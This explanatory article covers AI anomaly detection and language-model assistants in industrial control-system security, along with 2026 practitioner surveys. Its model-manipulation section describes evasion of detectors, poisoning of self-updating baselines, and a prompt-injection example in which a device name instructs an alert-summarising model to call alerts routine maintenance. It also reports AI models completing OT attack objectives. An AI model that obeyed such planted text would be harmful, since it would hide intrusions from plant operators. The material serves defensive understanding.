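# Concerns about reliability, data integrity and model manipulation in AI used for industrial cybersecurity

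## How AI is used to protect industrial systems and how it can fail

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as pumping water or generating power. The part of OT that runs a process, from the sensors to the operators' displays, is an industrial control system (ICS). Early ICSs ran on specialised equipment with no outside connections. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how operators have since adopted ordinary computers and network equipment and connected their plants to company networks and remote-access services. These connections give attackers more ways to reach a plant's systems.

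Some operators now use artificial intelligence to spot attacks. Most of these tools use machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Language models that explain alerts in plain words are newer. Many people who protect plants think these tools help but worry that the outputs are unreliable, that someone could corrupt the data, or that an attacker could manipulate the model itself. How serious each worry is depends a good deal on where in the plant the tool runs and what data it reads.

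### From the water tank to the security monitor

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. Its records are among the most widely used for testing detectors. In the first stage, water enters a tank through a motorised valve, MV101, and a sensor, LIT101, measures the level.

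A level reading begins as an electrical signal from the sensor. A transmitter filters out noise and scales the signal to a standard form, as IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains. The signal goes to a controller, an industrial computer often called a PLC (programmable logic controller). The controller continuously reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Each cycle takes milliseconds, according to Kumar and Vardhan's *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025). In an example from *Toward `verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017), the program compares the level with a threshold and closes the valve MV101 once the tank is full enough. The valve is the actuator, the device that physically changes something. Other control loops hold a quantity such as temperature or pressure at a target value, called the setpoint.

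*Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes how SWaT's controllers also make their data available to the supervisory system (SCADA), which staff use to monitor and control the whole plant through graphical displays. A data archive called the historian records the same values. According to Kumar and Vardhan, a historian entry typically holds the sensor's name, the time, the value, the unit and a quality flag that marks the value as good or bad. SWaT's historian stores 25 sensor readings and 26 actuator states every second. A security monitor can take its data from this archive, from network messages, or from both.

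In an arrangement like this, the display, the historian and the monitor all rely on data from the sensor and controller, and none of them measures the water independently. If someone alters the level reading at the sensor, all three receive the wrong level, and so does the controller. If someone alters only the display, the controller still uses the true level but the operator sees a false one.

### Why a wrong decision is costly

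*DAICS* (2020), a paper on a detector for SWaT, describes an attack that lowers the reported water level in a tank by half a millimetre a second for seven minutes, a total of 210 millimetres. The falsely low readings are meant to make the controller keep letting water in until the tank overflows, which can happen if a security tool misses the attack.

False alarms can also do damage. In a separate demonstration of anomaly detection for manufacturers, NIST used a simulated chemical reactor that becomes unstable without continuous control. If a security tool wrongly cut off such a reactor's controller, it could cause the instability it was meant to prevent. Even if the tool only raises alarms, a false one may lead staff to stop a healthy process.

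NIST's guide explains why industrial plants often cannot handle a suspected weakness as an office usually would, by installing an update and restarting the machine. Many processes run continuously, so the owner has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the operator need to test an update before installation, and some systems need to be revalidated afterwards. Equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes on operating systems that vendors no longer patch. Older devices may lack the memory for added security software, and some service agreements forbid it. Even a scan that sends messages to devices can make them unstable.

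These limits explain much of the appeal of passive monitoring tools. A detector that analyzes a copy of the traffic can cover machines that operators can't patch for months. NIST still advises caution with monitoring systems, including those with AI features, because they can directly affect the availability of the process.

### What the tools read and what they produce

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when behaviour departs from a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour. According to NIST's guide, some of these products use AI to update the baseline automatically as the plant changes.

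Network detectors learn from a period of ordinary traffic which devices exchange messages and which protocols and commands they use. Once in use, they read copies of messages, usually from a network switch, and issue alerts about particular events. The events in NIST's demonstration for manufacturers included an unknown device joining the network, an unauthorised change to a controller's program, and a controller receiving undefined commands in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Because these detectors only listen to traffic, they cannot inspect encrypted messages without special arrangements.

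Process detectors learn from sensor readings and actuator states. *DAICS* was trained on seven days of normal SWaT operation, with 51 values recorded each second. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also used data from the plant's historian. A trained process detector scores how unusual the current values are and raises an alarm if the score is high. It has no information about who sent a command and can't easily distinguish an attack from a fault. Digital twins are simulated copies of equipment that engineers compare with live readings. NIST says the anomalies found this way most often indicate maintenance problems or failures.

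Plant operators have reason to use network and process detectors together. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) notes that an attack may show up only in the physical measurements, only in the communication patterns, or in both. For example, copying a controller's program does not disturb the physical process, while tampering with a sensor's wiring may produce false values inside ordinary messages.

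Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of text and generate written answers to requests. An analyst might give one alerts, log entries and equipment manuals, and get back a summary, a likely explanation or a suggested next step. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, places predictive models in the operational layers of a plant and language models typically in the business network. There, language models may work on data that has left the operational technology (OT) network. The guidance also notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same alert can produce a different summary each time.

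Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* and found that they often struggle to diagnose an alarm after a system has raised it. An AI assistant that draws on more sources can give a fuller diagnosis, but each source can also introduce bad information. NIST researcher Vassilev's slides on language models in an enterprise show a model that draws on documents, databases and the web and can trigger calls to other software.

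### How a detector turns readings into an alarm

Many detectors of both the network and the process type work by reconstructing their input. They usually use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. The middle layer is too small to copy everything, so the network learns to use regularities in the data, such as the water level rising when more water flows in than out. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020), which applies the method to power-grid measurements, states that data with a different structure from the training data are highly likely to produce a larger error. Other detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones and compare the predictions with the actual readings.

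Call the actual readings x and the rebuilt or predicted ones x′. With n values, a common error score is the mean squared difference:

e = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The detector raises an alarm when e exceeds a threshold, τ. *Kitsune* (2018), a detector for network traffic, uses the square root of e.

In an invented example, a tank is filling through an open inlet valve, and its level at four successive moments is 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, where 1 is full. A reconstruction that misses each value by 0.01 has a mean squared error of 0.0001. An attacker then reports false levels of 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44 while the flow readings still show water coming in. Because the training data contain only rising levels under those conditions, the reconstruction might stay at the original rising values. The squared differences would then be 0, 0.0009, 0.0036 and 0.0081, with a mean of 0.00315, about thirty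 times the normal error.

The designer's choice of τ strongly affects the number of false alarms and misses. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which deals with engine faults and not attacks, sets τ at the mean error on healthy training data plus a multiple of the standard deviation, for example 2.5. A larger multiple gives fewer false alarms and more misses. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) sets τ at the 95th percentile of the training errors, so one training sample in twenty lies above it. If a plant logged a record every second and behaved exactly as it did in training, that rule would flag about 4,320 records a day even without an attack.

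An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also help with diagnosis. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) computes a separate error for each sensor once the total passes the threshold, to identify the signals that contribute most. An engineer can then check those signals first, though a stuck valve and a malicious command may produce similar errors.

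Researchers judge detectors partly by recall, the share of real attacks, or of attack records, that the detector flags. Two other standard measures are the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal records that trigger an alarm, and precision, which is the share of alarms that correspond to real attacks. In a day of 86,400 one-second records that includes a seven-minute attack, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 336 of the 420 attack records and about 860 normal ones, so its precision would be 28%. If that were the only attack in a year, the same detector's precision over the year would be roughly 0.1%. A product can group neighbouring records into one alarm to shorten the list, but the rarity of attacks still lowers precision. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true ones.

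### Unreliable outputs, corrupted data and manipulated models

An unreliable output is one that is wrong even though no attacker interfered. Suppose a utility replaces a worn pump with a stronger one. The flow readings are accurate and the plant is working normally, but the detector raises alarms all day because its baseline still describes the old pump. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change in the plant or its data over time that makes a model's baseline out of date. Language models can also hallucinate, which means they generate plausible but false answers.

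In a data-integrity failure, the data no longer describe the plant accurately. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that, since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has been accessing exposed controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The group used the vendors' own configuration software and did not need to exploit a software flaw. The FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. The manipulation did not depend on AI, but any AI tool that took its readings from the same corrupted source would have used the same false data. Data-integrity failures include sensor falsification, in which an attacker replaces true process readings with false ones, whether or not a model uses them. They also include accidental faults, such as a fouled sensor or a wrong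 clock.

In model manipulation, an attacker uses a model's inputs, files or instructions to exploit how it makes decisions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's vocabulary for such attacks. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers evasion and poisoning for predictive models and adds prompt injection for generative ones.

Evasion is choosing a trained model's inputs so that it fails to flag an attack. The attacker in the tank example could lower the reported level more slowly, or adjust the flow readings to match, so that the error stays under τ. Reporting a false level is already sensor falsification, and it is also evasion if the attacker picks the values to get past the detector. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that an attacker can use the same technique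 to set off false alarms until operators stop taking real ones seriously.

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later makes wrong decisions. Detectors that update their own baselines are an obvious target. Updating helps them adjust to gradual changes in normal operation, but an intruder who introduces small abnormal changes over several weeks may get the detector to treat them as normal.

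In prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that a language model will read, and the model wrongly treats the text as an instruction. For instance, an intruder might connect a laptop whose network name is an instruction to classify its alerts as routine maintenance. The network detector correctly flags the unknown device and copies its name into the alert. If the language model that summarizes alerts for the analyst follows the instruction, its summary will describe routine maintenance.

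## The qualified view that AI is worth using despite material risks

Many people who protect industrial systems know about these failures but think AI helps enough to be worth adopting, as long as people check its outputs and the plant limits what it can do. Jonathon Gordon, an analyst at the industrial cybersecurity research firm Takepoint Research, expects the most progress from organisations that expand their use of AI without giving it more authority than their controls and evidence can support. His comment appears in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release about a survey that Takepoint ran.

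Sananda, an industrial security consultant, argues in *Where AI belongs in OT and why secure integration matters* that an AI system becomes operational technology as soon as a plant deploys it. On that view, it should meet the same safety and security requirements as the equipment around it, even if that slows the rollout. Sananda compares AI with a new machine, which no responsible business would install without validating it and arranging oversight.

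People who hold this view often worry less about AI running a plant than about AI misleading the staff who run it. The *SME Questionnaire Form*, the trade publication Industrial Cyber's brief for expert contributors, describes the immediate concern as alerts, risk scores, summaries and recommendations that influence people despite limited operational context. For example, a model might rate a change to a controller's program as a likely attack because it has no access to the maintenance schedule. An analyst who trusts the rating could then disconnect an engineer's laptop during a legitimate update. The brief also covers AI features that vendors build into their products and general-purpose tools that employees use on their own initiative, so a plant may depend on AI without formally deciding to.

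Industrial customers also have unusually strict expectations of software. According to *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026), they are used to systems that behave predictably for five to ten years or more, and they buy from vendors they have dealt with for decades. AI's outputs vary, its behaviour over its lifetime is uncertain, and its computing costs may vary too. The paper claims that plant operators and technicians will turn off software the first time it produces a false result they can't explain. If so, unreliability reduces the benefits of AI as well as adding to its risks, because a detector gives no protection once staff turn it off. The paper also mentions workers' fears of surveillance and replacement, which a more accurate detector would not resolve.

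### How many practitioners hold this view

Takepoint Research's questionnaire, *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), asked whether the "potential benefits of AI in industrial cybersecurity outweigh the risks" and allowed one answer. Takepoint published the results on July 22, 2026, and according to the press release, 69.9% believed they do.

The release adds that "49% of that group" recognised material risks around reliability, data integrity, model manipulation and the need for human oversight. Read literally, this means 49% of the 69.9%, or about 34% of all respondents, so AI's supporters split about evenly between the qualified and unqualified views. However, the 69.9% may combine two answers, a plain yes and a yes that mentioned the risks. The 49% could then be the share of all respondents who chose the second answer, which the release described loosely, and qualified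 supporters would outnumber unqualified ones by more than two to one.

Takepoint also asked about cyberattacks on AI systems or operational data that lead to corrupted decisions and physical consequences, and the answers provide a rough check. Such attacks were a top-tier operational risk for 20.5% of respondents and an emerging priority for 43.4%, a total of 63.9%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33.8% of them (69.9 + 63.9 − 100) must have thought both that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and that these attacks deserve attention. So about a third of respondents held something like the qualified view, however one reads the 49%. The overlap is an imperfect measure because an attack on operational data need not involve AI. Takepoint also listed safety events, equipment damage and downtime as examples in the question, which may have made people more likely to express concern.

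The press release does not give a sample size, but its percentages suggest that about 300 people responded. The thirteen figures it gives to one decimal place all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 302, and no smaller total fits them all. Some larger totals would also fit, but 302 would be very unlikely to fit so well if the real number were different. With 302 respondents, the qualified group would be about 103 people on the literal reading and 148 on the other.

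Takepoint's sample wasn't random, so the 69.9% may be off by more than the roughly five percentage points expected for a random sample of that size. Takepoint used an online form and offered participants early access to the results and to an event about AI in OT security, so people already interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Company names were optional, so several answers could also have come from one organisation.

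The survey had three commercial sponsors, although its form promised "No vendor agenda". They were Industrial Cyber, Nozomi Networks, which sells AI-powered monitoring, and BlastWave, which sells a system that hides OT devices from attackers. The qualified view suits both vendors because the benefits of AI are a reason to buy Nozomi's products and the risks are a reason to buy BlastWave's. In the press release, BlastWave's chief executive, Tom Sego, advises companies to use AI for everything it can do in OT, but behind a perimeter designed to keep out attackers who also have AI.

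The figures may be accurate, but sponsors can choose which ones to publicise. Takepoint also asked whether organisations had experienced a "measurable, demonstrable benefit" from AI in their security work. The answers would be better evidence of AI's value than beliefs about potential benefits, but the release does not include them. It also does not compare the results with Takepoint's first survey, from 2024, so it doesn't show whether practitioners have become more or less confident.

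### What they have deployed and what they have protected

Far more respondents support using AI than have much experience with it. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of people, assuming 302 responded.

| Answer in Takepoint's 2026 survey | Share | People out of 302 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security | 87.7% | 265 |
| Applying AI to threat detection and alerting | 33.8% | 102 |
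| Applying AI to network monitoring and anomaly detection | 31.5% | 95 |
| Applying AI to support a security operations centre | 24.5% | 74 |
| Applying AI to incident response and triage | 22.2% | 67 |
| Have deployed AI for several security functions | 7.9% | 24 |
| Piloting AI agents for a security function | 16.2% | 49 |
| Using AI agents in production | 5.0% | 15 |
| Very confident in their AI's protection because they tested it | 7.6% | 23 |
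| Have mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes | 11.9% | 36 |

The 87.7% includes organisations that are only planning to use AI. The figures for individual functions probably include trials as well. The four largest add up to 112%, which is hardly possible if only 7.9% of respondents used AI for more than one function. Many respondents seem to have counted a pilot as a current use but not as a deployment.

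The most common uses involve reading data and alerting people. Takepoint separately defined AI agents as AI that can act without step-by-step human instruction. Nearly half of respondents had at least formally evaluated an agent for a security function, but only about 15 people reported having one in production. Most of the support for AI in this survey therefore comes from people who have not used an agent in production.

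Just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation, adversarial inputs or supply-chain compromise, in which someone tampers with a model or component before it reaches the plant. The 7.6% who were very confident because they had tested their controls would be between a fifth and a quarter of that group. Even tested controls wouldn't show that a tool is accurate, because a detector protected from tampering could still raise too many false alarms.

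The qualified view depends on human oversight, which is why it matters that 11.9% had mapped AI-driven decisions. For the water tank in the earlier example, an engineer would map what could happen after an alert. If the analyst isolates the controller, the inlet valve might stay open and the tank might overflow. The engineer could then require someone to check the valve before anyone isolates the controller. Without the map, staff may not realise that responding to an alert about a network device can cause a flood.

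The survey measures how many organisations report a safeguard, but risk also depends on what the AI can do and how often it is wrong, so the other 88% are not necessarily in danger. Some have no AI in their plants to map. Others may have a detector that only reads a copy of network traffic, which can do little direct harm. A company that has completed its map, however, might run an agent with permission to change settings.

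### Confidence in security tools and barriers to using AI

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, also surveyed industrial organisations in 2026. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) announces an October 6 webcast on the results. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that only 18% of respondents were very confident that their OT security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Another 55% were somewhat confident and said their general security tools gave partial coverage.

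The question behind these figures covered all of a plant's security tools, including those that don't use AI, and concerned attackers who use AI, so the figures don't measure trust in AI detectors. A respondent might have little confidence because an old rule-based product can't recognise new malware, and might want an AI detector for that reason. Takepoint's 7.6% comes from a different question, about whether the plant's own AI is safe from attackers.

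When SANS asked separately about defensive AI, respondents said the main limits on using it were a shortage of AI expertise or resources and uncertainty about whether they could trust the technology. Very few blamed poor data quality. The two main limits probably reinforce each other. If nobody at a plant knows how to test a detector, the staff have to take the vendor's word for how well it works. Hiring someone who can test it might reduce the distrust or show that it was justified.

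Industrial organisations are using AI in production despite the same doubts. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, and some of these systems can send commands back to the equipment. A security team may therefore have to protect AI that another department installed, even if it doesn't want AI for its own work.

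The survey's most alarming figure is that 58% of respondents said they had seen adaptive malware in the past year that was designed to evade OT detection. To report this accurately, a respondent has to find the malware, work out that it adapts and establish what it was designed to evade. Respondents at plants with poor monitoring might miss it and answer no, while others might attribute an ordinary infection to AI because AI attacks are in the news. The 58% is evidence of what defenders believe they are facing, which affects what they buy, but it is weak evidence of how many plants such malware has reached.

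Likewise, the 18% confidence figure can't be converted into a detection rate, because a team's confidence may not match how well its detector works. Measuring detection requires running known attacks against a tool and counting how many it flags.

Survey answers also depend on who responds. In a broader survey on AI in security, SANS Institute (2026) found that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI governance programme, while practitioners disagreed. Whether a programme exists is a matter of fact, so some of the answers must have been mistaken, unless people meant different things by "formal". Takepoint's figures on controls and mapping could have the same problem. Takepoint asked for respondents' job titles and departments, but its press release doesn't separate managers' answers from engineers'.

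The SANS webcast also had a sponsor, and a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor, co-presented it. In Help Net Security's article, OPSWAT's product chief recommends a "prevention-first strategy" that includes securing portable devices. As with Takepoint, a company that helps present the findings has something to sell in response to them.

### What practitioners want help with

Fung and colleagues' 18 interviews give more detail about the reasons behind these answers. The team asked why plants rarely use AI-based detection even though it can detect attacks. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning they followed prepared topics but left room for further questions. The year before, the same team presented a poster on what appears to be the same study, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024). The poster describes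 the interviewees as people who deal with ICS alarms, including engineers, vendors and consultants.

The poster divides staff's work with alarms into three stages. Before an incident, they set up the detection system. During one, they diagnose the alarm and respond to it. Afterwards, they manage the alarm system and try to improve it.

At the water tank, for example, engineers might set an alarm for a level above 90%. When the alarm appears, the operator has to decide whether the tank is really that full, the sensor has failed or someone has falsified the reading. The operator may also need to send a technician to look at the valve. Later, an engineer might search the alarm database, find that ripples on the water trigger the alarm every afternoon, and change the rule so that the alarm triggers only if the level stays high for a minute.

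Most research on AI for industrial security deals with the first stage. The interviewees often had difficulty with later tasks, such as diagnosis, so the researchers propose building AI tools for those. The benefit of AI depends on which task the tool performs, which complicates the idea that its benefits outweigh its risks. A more sensitive detector might even make the operator's job harder if it raises more alarms without explaining them.

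The companies in Takepoint's survey used AI most often for detection and monitoring, and less often for incident response and triage. They might therefore be buying tools for the part of the job where staff need less help. But the two studies asked different people about different categories, and some products sold for detection also help with diagnosis.

Diagnosis is also difficult for AI. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) point out in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that a machine-learning detector can raise an alarm without identifying which sensor or actuator the attacker manipulated. Attribution methods try to fill this gap by estimating how much each sensor and actuator contributed to the detector's output and ranking them accordingly.

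The poster summarises the team's tests of this idea. The researchers modified a simulator of a chemical plant to generate more than 200 attacks, built several neural-network detectors and adapted eight attribution methods to them. The methods performed well on some attacks, but did worse when the detector caught an attack early and when the attacker had manipulated a two-state actuator, such as a valve that is either open or shut. A combination of methods did better than any single one.

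The weakness in early detection is serious because an operator has the most time to prevent damage just after an attack begins. If the ranking is wrong at that point, a technician may spend several minutes checking a healthy sensor while the tank keeps filling. A display that marks the source as unknown until it can be identified might be safer than one that always shows a suspected source.

### Why they distrust vendors' tools and what might help

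In their poster, Fung and colleagues identified limited data collection, low trust in vendors' technology, technical capability and regulatory requirements as barriers to adopting AI. A plant can have accurate readings but store too few of them to train a detector, so the finding about data collection need not conflict with the SANS survey, in which few people blamed data quality. Respondents who lack the skills to build or test a model may also not have discovered problems with their data.

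Vendors' performance claims warrant scepticism. Some process detectors convert continuous readings, such as a tank level, into a few labels, such as low, medium and high. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports on a team in Aachen that compared common ways of doing this on datasets where the correct answers were known. One method, k-means clustering, groups similar values. Another, quantile-based binning, assigns about the same number of readings to each label.

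One method had the highest accuracy, another had the highest recall, and a third did best on measures that combined detection with timing. Buyers cannot tell which measure a vendor optimised for, although the choice affects whether the product misses subtle attacks or floods the control room with false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all records that a detector classifies correctly, can be especially misleading. In the earlier example of a day of one-second records with a single seven-minute attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would miss the whole attack, yet its vendor could truthfully advertise about 99.5% accuracy.

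Fung and colleagues recommend building trust through interactive pilot projects that show practitioners how a model works. For example, a vendor might run a detector alongside a plant's existing alarms for three months without connecting it to any controls. Operators could compare the detector's explanation for each alarm with what they found in the plant. They would also learn how many false alarms it produces under their own conditions, which a benchmark score can't show.

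Eighteen interviews can't show how many plant operators would change their minds after a pilot, and some of the interviewees may have been vendors with an interest in selling pilots. But other researchers have also concluded that it is worth consulting users before designing the tools. In *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, Nunes, Kayan and colleagues interviewed experts in ICS security to help make new defences, particularly those based on machine learning, more likely to be used in real plants.

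A plant would also learn much more from a pilot about false alarms than about missed attacks. Most plants will not be attacked during a three-month trial, so a detector that raises no alarms may be accurate or may be insensitive. To find out which, the plant and vendor would have to stage attacks, either on a simulator or by adding false readings to a copy of the data.

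## The case for faster adoption and the case for simpler measures first

Choosing a security tool through a three-month pilot followed by staged attacks is slow, and some people in the industry think attackers will strike plants before the testing is done. Others think plants should list their devices and change the default passwords before spending money on AI. Many public advocates of either approach work for companies that sell what they recommend.

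### Attackers who already use AI

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, argues that attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and target controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The paper followed four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity. The coalition is a Washington industry group whose founders included Honeywell, Claroty and Nozomi Networks, all of which sell OT security products.

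The coalition makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the Administration, covering baseline security, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruption. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), OTCC wants closer cooperation between AI developers, government agencies and infrastructure operators, and better cybersecurity funding for operators that are short of resources. A small water utility is unlikely to get AI-enabled defences without such help.

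More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a similar appeal in an open letter in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window* reports that they urged security vendors to supply AI-powered defences that infrastructure operators can use. They also asked frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The signatories, many of which would sell these products, did not commit to any deadlines or spending.

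Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested how much AI can help an attacker. The test, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), used an isolated imitation of a factory with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The team gave AI models the boundaries of the networks but no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models met all eight attack objectives, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. One model took a little over 16 minutes to get through the outer defences and start acting in the part of the network that runs the process.

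An analyst would have to notice an alert, understand it and reach the control room within those 16 minutes. This short window is a good reason to speed up defence, though a firewall rule that blocks unapproved commands also acts immediately and needs no AI. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so the test doesn't show how far they would have got in a plant that had changed its passwords.

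There is less evidence from real attacks. In January an attacker compromised the office network of a water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to investigate it. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that Claude helped the attacker identify an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial systems. Dragos, the security company that disclosed the case, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

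Over about six months in 2026, other attackers caused flooding and pressure loss at water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. According to Help Net Security, nobody had publicly attributed these incidents to AI as of October. However, The Free Press Journal mentions an attack on US water systems that used an apparently AI-generated script, so it isn't clear how much AI contributed to the year's attacks.

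Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the device security company Finite State, told Alspach that AI mainly lets attackers launch more ordinary attacks, and faster. Both sides can cite this claim. More attacks make action more urgent, but if the attacks are ordinary, ordinary defences should stop many of them.

AI may also let defenders do work that was previously too expensive. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, gives the example of a system that a town might depend on but that has only 12 copies in the world. Few vendors would develop protection for such a small market. Wieczorek thinks AI agents could make it affordable to customise defences for those 12 systems. Lower costs also help attackers, who can now afford to study equipment that exists at only one target.

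### Too few people and too much data

In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 industrial practitioners, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Infosecurity Magazine reports from the same survey that a third of organisations were deploying AI or automation to address potential staff shortages. Their most common investment was real-time threat and anomaly detection.

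The amount of data is also a problem. Even the small SWaT testbed records 51 values every second, or about 4.4 million a day. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), senior vice president Vikas Butaney argues that machine data in OT needs automated methods that go "beyond human capabilities". Cisco sells the networks that carry this data. But conventional alarms already check readings automatically, so AI's advantage would have to come from recognising combinations of readings that no rule covers, or from helping staff interpret alerts.

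Many security teams need help with alerts. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large infrastructure operators. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that respondents used seven security tools on average, and 59% said the tools made operations more complicated. Just over half still sorted alerts by hand or with a standard severity score. An AI tool that combined related alerts could save these teams time, but one that added more alerts of its own could make matters worse.

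Dragos sells EmberAI, an assistant that answers analysts' questions in plain language. According to Help Net Security's *Dragos unveils OT-native AI to help critical infrastructure teams prioritize threats faster* (2026), the company promotes it partly as a response to the shortage of OT security skills and says it helps analysts at every level of experience. Inexperienced analysts have the most to gain from such a tool but are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Its answers also won't include a veteran's unwritten knowledge of the plant unless someone records it first.

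AI also requires different skills. A plant that adopts it might need fewer people to read alerts but have to find someone who can test a model. In Cisco's survey, 34% of respondents named a lack of skilled talent among their biggest obstacles to adopting AI.

### Expected benefits and measured ones

Several 2026 surveys show wide support for AI in industrial defence. Cisco's survey had over 1,000 respondents at companies with annual revenues above $100 million. Honeywell, which sells industrial controls and security products, published a benchmark report that the Azerbaijani news agency Trend summarised in September. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* covers a survey of 600 professionals commissioned by the security services company Bridewell. Some of those respondents worked in finance and central government, so the results don't describe industrial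 plants alone.

| Survey | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Cisco | 85% expect AI to improve their cybersecurity |
| Palo Alto Networks | 91% expect AI-driven tools to help defend against AI-powered attacks |
| Honeywell | 72% report AI-enabled threat detection, and 23% report autonomous or agentic operation for it |
| Bridewell | 36% use AI to automate incident response |
| SANS | 33% are deploying AI or automation to overcome potential staff shortages |

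These figures measure expectations and use. None compares how many attacks a plant caught before and after it installed AI. The usage figures are also hard to compare with each other. Honeywell's 72% is more than twice the 33.8% in Takepoint's survey, perhaps because many monitoring products now include some AI and respondents differ on whether that counts as using AI.

Honeywell found that 22% of organisations with strong visibility of their equipment used autonomous AI for their inventories, compared with 8% of those with weak visibility. AI may have improved the inventories, or organisations with good inventories may have found it easier to adopt AI. Honeywell acknowledged that it can't tell which from its data.

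In the SANS survey, dedicated ICS/OT detection platforms caught 38% of the year's incidents, more than any other method, and 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding them. This is a good argument for monitoring, but not specifically for AI, because some of these platforms use learned baselines, some use fixed rules or signatures of known attacks, and many combine these.

The 38% isn't a detection rate either. Unnoticed incidents go unreported, so the true share may be lower. But if only half of the reported incidents happened at plants with such a platform, the platforms would have caught 76% of those they could have caught.

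Industrial organisations detect incidents faster than they did in 2019, but there is little sign that AI is the reason. SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* reports that most organisations that had an incident in 2019 took two to seven days to detect it, while over half in 2024 took less than 24 hours. Use of OT-specific monitoring rose from 33% to 52% over the same period. SANS described AI in 2024 as largely experimental, because organisations lacked uses for it and worried about safety and reliability. Unless respondents overlooked the AI inside their monitoring products, most of the improvement had other causes.

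By 2026, AI was more common but detection had slowed, and organisations caught only 41% of incidents within 24 hours. Defenders also had more to deal with, as the share of organisations with an incident had risen from 22% to 34% in a year. The slowdown doesn't support the claim that AI had made detection faster, though it doesn't show that AI made it worse.

The Palo Alto Networks survey comes closer to showing a benefit that organisations have already seen. In it, 15% of respondents said they contained incidents within minutes through automation, up from 10% a year earlier. The figure is self-reported, and automation can include tools that don't use AI, such as a fixed script that blocks an address. People who favour rapid adoption could fairly reply that AI tools are improving quickly and that surveys lag behind them. Martin Riley, Bridewell's chief technology officer, said AI had become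 valuable to businesses only in the past 12 months. A plant that waits for several years of data may be attacked before it has them.

### Inventories, segmentation and fixed rules

Supporters of simpler measures point to how intruders get in. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports on attacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. An AI detector might have flagged these intrusions, but taking the devices off the internet would have closed that route without the need to detect an attack.

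In SANS's separate survey on AI threats, 44% of respondents reported devices reachable from the internet as an initial way in for attackers, up from 33% in 2025. Help Net Security reports that the entry points were mostly the same as the year before. AI seems to have helped attackers find old weaknesses faster, so fixing them has become more urgent.

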